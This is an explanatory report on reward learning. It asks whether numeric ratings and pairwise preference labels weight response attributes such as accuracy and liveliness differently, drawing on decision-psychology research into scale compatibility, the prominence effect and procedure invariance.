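# Attribute weights in numeric ratings and pairwise labels for reward learning

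## How ratings and pairwise labels become reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses people like better. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other generative systems when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments, then train the system further to make high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler use is best-of-n, in which the system samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Both uses rely on the reward model's scores in place of human judgments, so a quirk in how people judged the sample can affect the finished system's behaviour.

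The judgments usually come in one of two formats. A numeric rating scores a single response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A pairwise label records which of two responses someone preferred, sometimes with an option to call a tie. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise labels and keeps ratings as a supplement. But Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that several of the best reward models of the time had learned from ratings.

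Psychologists who study decisions have found that the response mode, meaning the form in which people give an answer, can change which option ranks higher, so choosing a format may be more than a matter of convenience. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006, first published in 1990) traces the earliest such finding to 1968, when people priced gambles mainly by their payoffs but chose between them mainly by the probabilities of winning and losing. Whether something similar happens when people judge AI responses is a newer question, and stating it exactly requires some formal definitions.

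### One prompt in both formats

The prompt "Why do maple leaves turn red in autumn?" gets two responses. Response A is correct but dull. It explains that as the days shorten, the tree stops replacing its green chlorophyll and makes a red pigment, anthocyanin. Response B is lively and describes the tree packing its bags for winter, but it includes the mistaken claim that the red pigment is in the leaf all summer, hidden under the green. This is true of the yellow pigments but mostly false of the red one.

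Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats for the same responses, and their procedure will serve as the model here. In the rating format the annotator reads the prompt with one response and gives it a score from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with her own subjective judgment. She scores the other response separately. Each record consists of a prompt, a response and a number. Suppose A gets a 5. Bansal and colleagues rescale ratings to run from 0 to 1; if 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, the 5 becomes about 0.67. They then train a network $f_\theta$ to make this quantity small:

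$$L_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(f_\theta(x,y)) - a'\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $a'$ the rescaled rating, and $\theta$ the network's adjustable parameters. The reward $f_\theta(x,y)$ can be any real number. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all rated responses. If the network starts by giving A a reward of 0, $\sigma$ turns that into 0.5, and the squared error is about 0.03. Training moves the reward up towards 0.69, where the error is zero. Apart from $\sigma$, this is ordinary regression. Wang and colleagues omit $\sigma$ and predict the score directly.

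In the pairwise format the annotator sees the prompt with A and B together and picks one of them, or "equal". Bansal and colleagues drop the "equal" cases, since their training objective cannot use them. What remains is a prompt, a winner and a loser, with no number anywhere. A second network $g_\theta$ learns from these records by making the following small:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(g_\theta(x,y_a) - g_\theta(x,y_b)\right)\right]$$

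The preferred response is $y_a$ and the other is $y_b$. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the annotator picks $y_a$ under the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model also used to rank sports teams from match results. When the two rewards are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the reward for $y_a$ is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the differences, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

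Though it learns from pairs, $g_\theta$ can score a single response. This relies on the assumption that a preference depends on the quality of each item by itself and not on any interaction between the two, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states for images. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training conversational models in production with reinforcement learning guided by single-response scores from a Bradley–Terry model. Ratings and pairwise labels therefore both produce a function from one response to one number, and it is natural to treat them as two ways to get the same result.

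### What each format leaves out

A pairwise label records which response the annotator preferred, but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model can recover some of this information from many annotators' votes. It infers a larger gap when 95 percent pick A than when 55 percent do, but only by assuming that lopsided votes mean large differences in quality. Developers can also ask annotators how strong their preference is. Wang and colleagues had annotators grade each choice as slightly better, better or much better, and one version of their loss gives stronger preferences more weight. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, but merged the top two and discarded the rest.

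Ratings record how much better one response is than another, but raters use the scale differently. Bansal and colleagues found that their human annotators gave a perfect 7 to a large share of responses, while their AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did so less than 5 percent of the time. If one rater scores every response a point lower than another, their ratings give the regression model different targets, even if the two would make the same choice between any pair. Ratings are also too coarse to capture some preferences. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators scored two responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compared them. When the scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of cases.

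In the same data, the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference, which suggests that the two formats are related. But the annotators had just rated both responses when they compared them, and people like to be consistent, so rating and comparing in separate sessions might have produced less agreement.

Harsh raters and missing gaps affect how far apart responses sit, but they need not affect which one ranks highest. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) examined spacing and order separately in experiments on gambles. Changing the mix of gambles that people saw shifted the spacing of their judgments but barely changed the order. Changing the response mode from attractiveness ratings to buying prices changed the order as well. Neither response mode was a choice between two options, so the result does not directly apply to pairwise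 labels. It does show that a change of order needs an explanation beyond people's habits with a scale.

### Attributes and their weights

One such explanation starts by taking the response apart. An attribute is a property of a response that can affect how someone judges it, such as accuracy, length, tone or whether it follows instructions. Lambert makes the point that a reward model compresses a long list of these into one number. The simplest picture of a judgment $J$ is a weighted sum:

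$$J(y) = w_1 z_1(y) + w_2 z_2(y) + \dots + w_K z_K(y)$$

where $z_k(y)$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in response $y$, $K$ is the number of attributes, and $w_k$ is how far one more unit of that attribute moves the judgment. Real judgments are surely less tidy (a wrong drug dose can sink an answer however charming the rest of it is), but the sum is good enough to state the problem. It also has a long history in statistics. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace a version of the Bradley–Terry model with exactly this form back to 1973.

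Suppose response A scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for liveliness, while response B scores 6 and 8. With a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on liveliness, A totals 21 and B totals 20. Multiplying both weights by ten changes the totals to 210 and 200 but leaves A ahead. The order depends on the ratio of the weights, here 2 to 1, which makes one point of accuracy worth two points of liveliness. "Attribute weight" will therefore mean how much a given change in one attribute moves the judgment relative to the other attributes.

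There is a second reason to stick to ratios, and it comes from noise. Suppose that whenever an annotator sizes up a response she arrives at $J$ plus some random error, and that she picks whichever response comes out higher. Sun and colleagues show that if the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Now let the errors be $s$ times as large. The probability that she picks A becomes

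$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{w_1}{s}\,\big[z_1(A) - z_1(B)\big] + \dots + \frac{w_K}{s}\,\big[z_K(A) - z_K(B)\big]\right)$$

and no quantity of choices will reveal $w_k$ and $s$ separately, because they occur only in the combination $w_k/s$. Economists who model choices know this well. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, notes that it is common to set the scale to 1 and move on, and adds that the scale has not thereby ceased to exist. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned market researchers that the unit of such a scale varies inversely with the error variance.

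Comparing a single coefficient across groups can mislead when the groups differ in $s$. Suppose careful annotators have $s = 1$ and tired ones have $s = 4$, and all of them have the weights 2 and 1. The fitted coefficients are 2 and 1 for the careful group, and 0.5 and 0.25 for the tired group. The ratio is 2 in both groups because $s$ cancels, so the tired annotators make the same trade-off, only less reliably. Someone who looked only at the accuracy coefficient would wrongly conclude that they care a quarter as much about accuracy.

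Coefficients from ratings also have an arbitrary unit, the point on the scale. A rater who compresses her judgments into the range from 4 to 7 has coefficients half as large as those of a rater who spreads the same judgments from 1 to 7. This difference also cancels in the ratio of the accuracy coefficient to the liveliness coefficient. A fair comparison between formats therefore compares that ratio in the ratings with the same ratio in the choices, with both attributes measured the same way in each format. If the two ratios differ, neither an overall difference in noise nor a uniform compression of the scale can explain it.

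### Procedure invariance

Most work on reward learning takes for granted that the ratios do not differ. Decision researchers call this assumption procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) compares it with physical measurement, where different procedures should agree on which of two objects is heavier. For the maple leaves, procedure invariance means that anyone who would choose A over B should also give A the higher rating.

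The assumption is easiest to see in Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, who propose a single framework for learning from many kinds of human feedback, from comparisons to the act of switching a robot off. They treat every piece of feedback as a roughly rational choice from some set of options. To combine $n$ pieces of feedback, $c_1$ to $c_n$, they multiply the probabilities:

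$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

$C_i$ is the set of options the person had, $\psi_i$ translates an option into the behaviour it stands for, and $\beta_i$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. All three can vary with the type of feedback, as the subscript $i$ indicates. The reward $r$ has no subscript because the model assumes procedure invariance, meaning that the same reward underlies every type of feedback.

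*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) argues that some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others, and found that estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind led to better rewards, even when people's errors were systematic. But $\beta$ multiplies the entire reward, so, like $1/s$ above, it cannot change the ratio of two weights.

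Simulations can assume from the start that an annotator's ratings and comparisons express the same values. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated both kinds of feedback from the same task's rewards. They produced ratings by sorting an agent's returns (its accumulated rewards) into ten bins, and comparisons from differences in rewards. They acknowledge that real feedback may contain various biases, and they encourage studies with people. Liu and colleagues make a weaker, related assumption for graded comparisons only, that moving from two grades to five should not bias the average label.

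Developers also assume procedure invariance when they convert ratings into pairs by declaring the higher-rated response the winner. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments and got comparatively weak Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that rating responses one at a time sets up different expectations from ranking them. The result is suggestive but weak evidence that attribute weights differ between the two tasks, since the coarseness of a five-point scale might explain it instead.

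How much the assumption matters depends on what one thinks a reward is. If it estimates something people already have, a failure of invariance is serious. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked in what sense preferences exist if different procedures rank the same options differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes the more modest view that the reward represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator happens to use. On that view, two formats may have different rewards, and the developer has to decide which one to optimise.

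### The hypothesis

Ratings and pairwise labels may weight attributes differently for two reasons. When people answer with a number, they give more weight to attributes that resemble the scale (scale compatibility). When they choose, they give more weight to the attribute they find most important or can most easily defend (the prominence effect). If both effects hold for AI responses, reward models trained on the two formats will trade attributes off at different rates. The evidence for these effects comes from studies of such things as gambles and job applicants. Applying them to AI labels is an inference that no experiment appears to have tested directly.

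In the maple leaf example, an annotator asked to choose between the responses might easily justify preferring A because B gets a fact wrong. She weights accuracy 2 to 1, and A wins by 21 to 20. Asked on another day to rate each response by itself, she finds it easy to turn her enjoyment of B into a high number, but hard to decide how many points to deduct for a mistake about pigments. (The idea that liveliness suits a rating scale better than accuracy does is a guess made for this example.) Her weights are now equal, so B comes out ahead by 14 to 12, and she gives B a 6 and A a 5, although she noticed the mistake on both days. With enough labels like hers, the regression model trained on ratings would learn to score the lively answer higher, while the Bradley–Terry model trained on choices would learn to score the accurate answer higher.

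## Why a numeric rating may favour attributes that resemble the scale

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, suggested that people give an attribute more weight when it is compatible with the kind of response they have to give. This general rule might explain why the maple leaf annotator's ratings favoured the lively answer. Scale compatibility is the form of the rule that concerns the scales on which people receive information and give responses.

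The idea came from engineering psychology. Four burners in a square are easier to control with four knobs in a square than with four in a row, and people react faster to a light on the left if its key is also on the left. Slovic and colleagues extended the idea from speed and accuracy to how much weight people give an attribute. An attribute that resembles the form of the answer should be easier to use and should also count for more.

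A numeric rating may favour attributes that resemble the scale for two reasons. First, when an attribute is in a different form from the answer, people have to translate it, which takes effort and introduces errors, so the attribute may lose some of its influence. Second, the form of the answer may direct people's attention to features that resemble it. Judgments of similarity illustrate this second reason, because people look mostly at shared features when judging how similar two things are and at distinguishing features when judging how different they are. East and West Germany had many features of both kinds, so people could judge them both more similar to each other and more different from each other than Sri Lanka and Nepal.

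One of the two causes could be present without the other. For example, a table for converting ranks into dollars would save people the effort of translating, but it wouldn't necessarily change where they look.

### Dollars and ranks

In Study 1, 77 Stanford students saw a list of 12 large American companies, with each company's 1986 market value in billions of dollars and its rank from 1 to 100 by 1987 profits. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by 1987 market value. The study offered a $75 prize for the most accurate predictions as an incentive. Both groups had the same information and were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

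Slovic and colleagues fitted a regression to each group's average predictions. Let $D_i$ be company $i$'s 1986 value in dollars and $R_i$ its profit rank, both standardised, with ranks reversed so that higher is better. Then

$$d_i = \alpha_d D_i + \beta_d R_i, \qquad r_i = \alpha_r D_i + \beta_r R_i$$

where $d_i$ is the average prediction in dollars and $r_i$ the average prediction in ranks. The relative weight of the dollar predictor in each group is

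$$A_d = \frac{\alpha_d}{\alpha_d + \beta_d}, \qquad A_r = \frac{\alpha_r}{\alpha_r + \beta_r}$$

and a value of .5 would mean that the two facts counted equally. If the form of the answer made no difference, $A_d$ and $A_r$ would be about the same. In fact $A_d$ was .64 and $A_r$ was .32. As a ratio of weights, the dollar figure counted about 1.8 times as much as the profit rank for students predicting dollars, and about half as much for students predicting ranks. Since these are ratios, a stretched or compressed scale can't explain the difference.

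The shift reversed the predicted order of two of the companies. Chevron had been worth $18.0 billion and ranked 26th in profits, while Dow Chemical had been worth $15.5 billion and ranked 16th. Students predicting dollars put Chevron ahead, at $21.3 billion to Dow's $20.5 billion, while those predicting ranks put Dow ahead, at 26th to Chevron's 30th.

The regression used averages across people, its two predictors were correlated, and the relation between dollars and ranks need not be a straight line. Slovic and colleagues therefore also ran a test that used only the order of each student's own predictions. In 21 pairs, one company had the higher dollar value and the other had the better profit rank. Students predicting dollars favoured the company with the higher dollar value 72 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for students predicting ranks. No student compared two companies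 directly; the researchers inferred the order from separate predictions, much as developers do when they turn ratings into pairs.

### Grades, and a version without numbers

In Study 2, 258 people at the University of Oregon predicted how ten students would do in a History course from each student's letter grade in one of two other courses, English Literature or Philosophy, and class rank in the other. Half of them predicted a grade and half predicted a rank. The researchers varied which course had the grade, so the result can't depend on literature being a better guide to history. The relative weight of the grade was .51 for people predicting grades and .40 for people predicting ranks. When one student had the better grade and another the better rank, people predicting grades favoured the student with the better grade 58 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people predicting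 ranks. The effect was in the same direction as with the companies, but smaller.

Anchoring and adjustment, the tendency to start from one value and adjust too little, is a simple explanation for the results of both studies. Someone predicting a grade from a B+ in Philosophy and a rank of 66th in Literature may start from the B+, because it is already a grade, and move down to allow for the rank. Adjusting too little would give the B+ too much weight.

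To test whether anchoring was the whole cause, Slovic and colleagues asked for choices instead of numbers. They showed 78 Stanford students 20 pairs from the same list. Half picked the student in each pair who would get the higher grade in History, and half picked the one who would get the higher rank. Because participants didn't have to produce a number, they didn't need one to start from. The grade group still picked the student with the better grade 56 percent of the time, against 49 percent in the rank group. This 7-point gap is less than half the 16-point gap in the numeric version, though the participants also came from a different university. Anchoring probably contributes, as Slovic and colleagues concluded, but a smaller effect remains without it.

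Everyone in the choice version made pairwise choices, yet the wording of the question still affected the attribute weights. By analogy, pairwise labels for reward learning might show some of a rating scale's effects if annotators are asked "Which response deserves the higher score?" rather than "Which response do you prefer?"

### Gambles and attractiveness ratings

In both studies, one of the attributes had the same unit as the answer. The rest of the chapter deals with preferences, where the shared unit was money. According to the compatibility account, the prize counts for more when people price gambles than when they choose between them because prices and prizes are both in dollars. If so, the effect should be weaker when the prizes aren't money. In Study 3, 248 students chose between bets and priced them. A reversal occurred when someone chose the bet that was more likely to win but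 put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Reversals fell from 41 percent with cash prizes to 24 percent with prizes such as cinema passes and a trip to Hawaii. Some reversals were still to be expected with non-cash prizes, since people can put a rough price on something like a holiday.

Eye-tracking has since supported the proposed role of attention, at least for money. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) had 30 students price gambles and 29 others rank them in sets of six. For each look at the probability, the pricing group looked at the prize an average of 1.42 times and the ranking group 0.73 times. The two groups saw different screen layouts, but the result held in several checks designed to rule out layout as the cause. The link between looking at a long shot and overpricing it was modest, so attention may be only part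 of the mechanism.

A result about delayed payments is more relevant to AI labels, because it includes a rating. In Study 4, 169 students considered options such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time but gave it the higher price only 25 percent of the time. People price options one at a time but choose between them side by side, so Slovic and colleagues considered that people might give money more weight when they judge an option alone, whether or not they answer in dollars. To test this, they repeated the study with 184 new students, who rated each option's attractiveness from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. These students chose the earlier payment 75 percent of the time and rated it higher 76 percent of the time. Reversals dropped from 52 percent to 11 percent.

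This result gives some reason to doubt that scale compatibility applies directly to AI responses. An attractiveness rating, like a quality score, shares no unit with the attributes, and here it favoured the same options as choice did. If that were typical, rating a response from 1 to 7 would give attributes about the same weights as choosing between two responses.

Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that gambles can be an exception, since people favour the likely win even more strongly in ratings than in choices. They suggest that a rating scale from 0 to 100 resembles a probability, which has the same range. Rubaltelli, Dickert and Slovic (2012), in *Response mode, compatibility, and dual-processes in the evaluation of simple gambles*, found a similar pattern on a scale from −5 to 5. Their 37 participants rated gambles and stated how much they would pay to play them. For gambles with something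 to win, the standardised coefficient of the probability was .79 in ratings and .59 in prices, while that of the prize was .20 and .69. A scale from −5 to 5 doesn't look much like a percentage, so any resemblance has to be looser. Perhaps it is that the scale and probability both have fixed ends, while a sum of money can always be bigger.

Fixed ends may matter for a different reason. In *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles* (2007), Bateman, Dent and colleagues had 297 students each rate a single gamble from 0 to 20. Quadrupling the chance of winning, from 7 in 36 to 28 in 36, raised the average rating from 6.4 to 14.0. Quadrupling the prize, from $3 to $12, raised it only from 9.4 to 10.8. The researchers argue that people can tell at once that 7 in 36 is a poor chance, but have no clear sense of how good $9 is. In another experiment, a 7 in 36 chance of $9 averaged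 9.4. When the researchers added a 29 in 36 chance of losing 5 cents, which made the gamble strictly worse, the average rose to 14.9. The tiny loss apparently made the $9 look good. Resemblance to the scale can't explain this, because neither the scale nor the prize had changed. Ideas about compatibility had inspired the original design, but the researchers came to prefer an explanation based on how easily people can judge each attribute.

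People may also combine the attributes differently without changing their weights. In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* (Mellers, Chang and colleagues, 1992), ratings fitted a model that adds the value of the probability to the value of the prize, while prices fitted one that multiplies them. Suppose a safe bet has values of 0.9 for probability and 0.2 for prize, and a long shot has 0.3 and 0.7. The safe bet scores higher when the values are added (1.1 to 1.0), but the long shot scores higher when they are multiplied (0.21 to 0.18). This is a serious alternative explanation for the results on pricing gambles. It is less convincing for Study 1, because there is no obvious reason to multiply a company's market value by its profit rank, and an additive model fitted both groups' average predictions almost perfectly.

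### What could resemble a quality score

A score from 1 to 7 has no unit in common with a paragraph about maple leaves, but Slovic and colleagues mention two other features that might make an attribute compatible with a scale. Higher values of the attribute might correspond to higher values on the scale, or the two might use similar numbers. We can use these features to guess which attributes of AI responses a quality score might favour.

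Errors are an obvious candidate because people can count them. Professional evaluation of translations even has a standard way to turn errors into a score, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, write as

$$\text{score} = -5 \times (\text{major errors}) - 1 \times (\text{minor errors})$$

so that one major and two minor errors give −7. On a scale like this, which counts down from perfection, errors are practically the unit. On an ordinary scale from poor to excellent they are not, and they run in the wrong direction, since more errors mean a lower score. Compatibility therefore predicts that errors gain weight when annotators deduct points and gain much less when they award them. For the maple leaves, deducting points would favour the accurate response A, the opposite of what the annotator's ratings did in the earlier example.

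Kocmi and colleagues developed a method in which annotators first mark every error as major or minor, then score the translation from 0 to 100. They describe the marks as priming the annotators for the score, so the method uses the attention mechanism deliberately. In a test on translations from English to German, the scores ranked 94.9 percent of pairs of systems in the same order as expert error counts. Scores from raters who had not marked errors agreed less well with the expert counts. Those raters put a human translation in the second group, while the expert counts put it alone at the top. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that unaided scoring is more sensitive to fluency and style. Different people used the different methods, and none of them chose between translations, so the test does not compare ratings with pairwise labels. But it does make it doubtful that asking only for a number draws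 attention to a count of errors, which seems to require a separate step.

The labels on a scale may also create a resemblance. One prompt in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) gives GPT-4 a list of marked errors and asks for a score from 0 to 100, where 66 means that the translation preserves most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes. A judge can compare meaning and grammar with that description directly, but would have to work out how tone relates to it. If labels affect compatibility in this way, rewording them could change the attribute weights even when the numbers stay the same.

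The number of instructions a response follows fits a rating scale better than errors do. If a prompt lists seven requirements and the scale runs from 1 to 7, a response that meets five of them readily suggests a score of 5, because the numbers correspond and more is better on both. Compatibility predicts that instruction-following will gain weight relative to an attribute such as tone when annotators rate instead of choosing. The gain should shrink when the prompt makes one vague request, or when it lists twenty requirements and the count no longer lines up with the scale. Annotators in a study of both formats counted broken instructions, but this isn't by itself evidence that ratings favour this attribute, since five requirements met against four is just as easy to use in a choice.

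Length is a quantity, so it might fit naturally with a numeric score. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 responses that 1,396 people rated from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, the strongest association among the twelve features analysed. Relevance to the prompt came second at 3.69. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the data contain no separate pairwise choices, and reward models and automatic judges that imitate human preferences also favour long responses. Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence that extra length makes up for more of some other fault in ratings than in choices. Chen and colleagues also found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so raters may have rewarded length as a sign of substance,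 regardless of the scale.

If an attribute resembles the rating scale simply because it runs from less to more, ratings should favour length. If it must also have fixed ends, as probability does, ratings should give length less weight, because length, like prize money, has no fixed upper end. Until someone settles which resemblance matters, the hypothesis is compatible with either result.

The remaining candidate, an attribute that already has a score on the same scale, is closest to the original studies. Suppose an annotation form shows a score from 1 to 7 for accuracy but describes tone in a written comment. This is nearly the same setup as Study 1, so accuracy should gain weight in an overall rating from 1 to 7. But if every attribute has its own score from 1 to 7, compatibility favours none of them.

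Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, ran an experiment much like that second case. They described medical treatments by effectiveness and pain relief, both from 0 to 100, and had participants rate each treatment on the same scale. Participants also did a matching task, filling in a missing value to make two treatments equally good. In the group that saw only these two attributes, effectiveness had 1.85 times the weight of pain relief in matching and 4.25 times in ratings. The group had just 16 people, and the analysis of ratings left out four of them. Still, both attributes fitted the scale equally well, so compatibility with the rating can't explain why effectiveness, the more important attribute, had a greater relative weight in ratings than in matching.

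*The Scale Effect* (Hosseini and Le Mens, 2020) reports four studies with 2,560 participants, which found that when people combined two ratings of a product, the rating on the larger scale affected their valuation more. If a form scores accuracy out of 100 and style out of 5, raters might therefore give accuracy more weight whatever the scale of the overall score, whereas compatibility would predict that they favour style when the overall score is out of 5.

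None of these candidates would help the lively response about maple leaves. It would benefit only if a quality score resembled the strength of a feeling. Rubaltelli and colleagues offer some support for this resemblance, noting that researchers also use attractiveness ratings to measure emotional reactions. They argue that people rate gambles by overall impression but deliberate when pricing them. Consistent with this, their participants studied each gamble for 3.3 seconds before rating it and 4.3 seconds before pricing it. It is unknown whether a lively response benefits in the same way, and an annotator who cares about facts may also feel strongly about mistakes.

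### The missing measure

Resemblances are easy to come up with because nobody has a measure of them. Slovic and colleagues admit that they have no independent procedure for assessing compatibility, and Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, adds that there is no formal definition either. An explanation based on compatibility can therefore become circular, as when a researcher concludes that length must be compatible with ratings because it counts for more in them.

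Slovic and colleagues reply that the idea isn't circular as long as experimenters can manipulate compatibility. In their example of a car's turn signal, moving the lever left for a left turn is obviously more compatible than moving it right, even without a measure of compatibility. An experiment can then test whether drivers do better with the first design. Similarly, a dollar figure plainly fits a prediction in dollars better than a prediction in ranks.

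This is a good defence of Studies 1 and 2, where the form of the answer determined which attribute should gain before anyone answered. Everyone agrees that an amount in dollars resembles an answer in dollars. The defence doesn't yet work for AI responses, because reasonable people could disagree about whether accuracy or liveliness is more like a scale from 1 to 7. To use it there, researchers will have to say in advance which attribute should gain, then vary the resemblance while keeping the responses fixed, for instance by having some annotators award points and others deduct them.

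Even when an attribute clearly resembles the scale, the resemblance may not affect ratings much. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, studied options without risk, described by attributes such as price and quality. People were more likely to prefer the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose than when they matched values or named a price, and ratings fell in between. This effect was much stronger than the effect of scale compatibility. Judging AI responses is more like comparing price and quality than pricing a gamble, so if ratings and choices of responses differ, how people choose may be a larger cause than scale compatibility.

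## Why a choice may favour the attribute that is easiest to justify

Choosing between options can shift weight towards an attribute even when it does not resemble the form of the answer. In 1988, Tversky and colleagues gave participants several problems, including one in which about 600 people a year were dying on Israel's roads and the government was considering two safety programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million a year, while Programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the participants who chose between the programmes picked X.

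Other participants did a matching task, filling in one missing figure to make the programmes equally good. Suppose the missing figure is the cost of X, and someone writes $40 million. The real cost is higher, so her answer implies that she prefers Y. When the researchers inferred preferences this way, only 4 percent of participants favoured X.

X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 per additional life saved. People who choose X value a life at more than that, while matching answers that favour Y imply a lower value. Most choosers therefore gave lives more weight, relative to money, than nearly all the matchers did. This is the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching. The gap was smaller in other problems, such as one about hiring an engineer. Scale compatibility may also have widened the gap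 in the problem with X and Y, since filling in a cost draws attention to money.

Tversky and colleagues explain the effect by how people reach each kind of answer. To choose, a person can simply take the option that is better on the most important attribute. That rule doesn't help when the task is to write down a cost, because arriving at a figure requires trading lives against money. Fischer and Hawkins call this fit between task and method "strategy compatibility". Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, emphasise the goal of the task instead. They propose that people give the most important attribute more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal, and three studies supported this idea over its rivals.

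### Importance and justifiability

Neither explanation requires anyone to defend a choice. The most important attribute can also be the easiest to justify to a critic, as with "it saves more lives", but the two can differ. Someone choosing between two birthday poems may care most about charm, but find it much easier to point out that one of them breaks the requested limit of eight lines. Her choice will give more weight to charm if importance drives it, and to the line limit if justifiability does.

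Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, review evidence that people facing a choice look for reasons, both to resolve the conflict between options and to justify the decision to themselves and others. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied two ways a third option can change how people see the original two. In the attraction effect, the third option is clearly worse than one of the original two, which gives people a reason to choose that original option. In the compromise effect, an option is chosen more often because the third option makes it the middle one. Both effects tended to be stronger among participants who expected to justify their decisions to others.

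These results support the idea that people choose what they can defend, but give less support to the idea that the easiest option to defend is the one that does best on the most important attribute. A mid-priced camera of middling quality isn't the best on price or on quality, yet people chose such compromises more often when they expected to explain their choice. Both effects also need a third option, and a pairwise label compares only two.

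Selart (1996), in *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice*, tested more directly whether giving reasons strengthens the prominence effect. Forty students at Göteborg University first did a matching task on medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief, both scored from 0 to 100. On average, one point of effectiveness was worth 1.89 points of pain relief. Selart then built pairs in which this ratio made the more effective treatment slightly worse overall. In one pair, treatment A had 41 for effectiveness and 36 for pain relief, while treatment B had 36 and 46. Multiplying effectiveness by 1.89 and adding pain relief gives A 113.5 and B 114.0. New participants still tended to favour the more effective treatment, as the prominence effect predicts.

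In three experiments with such pairs, Selart told some participants that their answers would remain confidential and others that a class would discuss them. In the first, 80 students explained their answers at the end. In the second, which had 40 students, those who expected a discussion wrote a justification immediately after each answer. In the third, 48 students answered as if they were physicians, a role that Selart hoped would make the more effective treatment look like the correct answer. Expecting to have to justify an answer had no reliable effect in any of the three experiments.

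With only 10 or 12 people in each condition, these experiments could easily have missed a modest effect, and Selart suspects that the prospect of a class discussion put too little pressure on participants. Even the direction of the effect is unclear. According to Selart, earlier work by Simonson and Nye found a larger prominence effect among people who had to account for their choices, but a smaller one when people justified each choice straight away. The link between justifying a choice and favouring its most important attribute is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the prominence effect itself.

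### Ratings compared with choices

Most research on prominence compares choice with matching, whereas AI labels are usually choices or ratings. Fischer and Hawkins are especially useful because they included all three, and found that ratings fell between the other two. If $\rho$ is the weight of the most important attribute divided by the weight of the other, the simplest reading of this result is

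$$\rho_{\text{choice}} > \rho_{\text{rating}} > \rho_{\text{matching}}$$

Unlike matching, rating an option doesn't require people to work out how much of one attribute would make up for a loss in the other, so they can still go mostly by the more important attribute. The gap between choices and ratings should therefore be smaller than the gap between choices and matching in the road safety problem. If two thirds of people choose X and 4 percent favour it in matching, the share who rate it higher could be anywhere between those two figures.

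Fischer and Hawkins also asked people how strongly they preferred one option to the other. Like choices, these judgments favoured the most important attribute more than ratings did. If the same holds for AI responses, annotators who give graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" or "much better", will weight attributes much as they do in a plain choice.

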